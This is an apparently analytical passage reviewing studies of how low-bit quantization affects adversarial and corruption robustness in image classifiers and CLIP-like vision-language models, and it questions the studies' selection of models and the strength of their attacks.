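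*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* reports a robustness gain for 2-bit activations at an attack strength of 1/255, which supports the direction of RobustMQ's result. Rounding only the weights to 2 bits gave a much smaller gain, 7.31 percent. These networks were trained from random weights, so extra fine-tuning of an existing network cannot explain the gains. The image-resizing mismatch that may affect RobustMQ's baselines cannot explain them either. The size of the real gain is less certain, because most of the lead in RobustMQ under PGD disappeared when all the attacks were counted.

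Pavlitska and colleagues summarize what each study concluded about quantization but do not consider whether its attacks had failed. They also omit the paper by Bernhard and colleagues, which would have raised that question. They state that quantization has no effect once an attack exceeds the critical strength, but Gorsline and colleagues found no effect only at that strength, and above it they found that fewer bits helped.

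The review lists one quantization study on ImageNet, from 2019. That study combined quantization with pruning and adversarial training, then tested the resulting model with FGSM, BIM and transferred attacks. The review presents the study as evidence that quantization can help. Because the study made three changes together and used no strong attack, its results are weak evidence about the effect of bit-width.

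### Corruptions and vision-language models

All of RobustMQ's quantized networks lost accuracy on corrupted images, whereas Bouguerra and colleagues found that accuracy on such images improved by an average of 8.9 percent in relative terms with 8-bit weights and activations. Bouguerra and colleagues applied 16 quantization methods to ten vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP, and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. The methods that needed data used 1,000 image-caption pairs.

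The improvement comes from tests on CIFAR-10-C with four corruptions at the middle severity: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness and contrast. They exclude impulse noise, under which RobustMQ's quantized ResNets were least accurate. Da Silva and colleagues also found gains on corrupted CIFAR images, so testing on small, enlarged images may give quantized networks an advantage. Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization generally helped more on datasets of low-resolution images.

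The study also tested quantized models on four ImageNet variants without added noise: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong), ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. The models generally lost some accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The study therefore gives no evidence that lower precision improves robustness on ImageNet-like pictures.

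The gain also depends on which models are included. The robustness results cover only "successful" quantizations, which lost less than 2 percent of their accuracy on ordinary images. In the study's tests of whether models recognize unfamiliar images, that rule kept 48 percent of the results with 8-bit weights and 12 percent of those with 4-bit weights. RobustMQ has a similar selection problem with its failed 2-bit networks, but in this study the problem affects 8-bit models too. Across a broader set of tests, quantization after training reduced accuracy by more than 5 percent of its original value in 44.1 percent of cases, and quantization-aware training did so in 25.0 percent.

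Bouguerra and colleagues explain the mixed results by how rounding affects a model's internal features. They split the features into components ordered by how much they vary between images. Rounding error is about the same size in every component, so it first obscures those that vary least. These components carry fine detail, which noise easily disturbs but a model may need to recognize a sketch. After quantization-aware training, models classified images better from the few components that vary most and worse from those that vary little.

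The explanation also fits their finding that quantized models relied more on the background in photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds. Simple post-training quantization widened the relative accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. LSQ combined with a rotation of the activations, which spreads extreme values over many dimensions before rounding, did not significantly change the gap at 8 or 6 bits but widened it by 4.0 points at 4 bits.

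Some of the disagreement may still reflect real differences between models. Successful 8-bit quantization made ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, much better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, while most of the transformers changed little. Quantization also often made confidence scores more reliable in models trained on carefully selected images, but it made them less reliable in models trained on unfiltered web images.

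Studies of conventional networks also leave the corruption question open. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a study of street-scene segmentation in which compressed networks handled corruptions better than the original, but those networks were pruned as well as quantized. Testing all of Bouguerra and colleagues' models, including those quantized unsuccessfully, on the whole of ImageNet-C would show whether the models differ from RobustMQ's or their earlier test was just easier.
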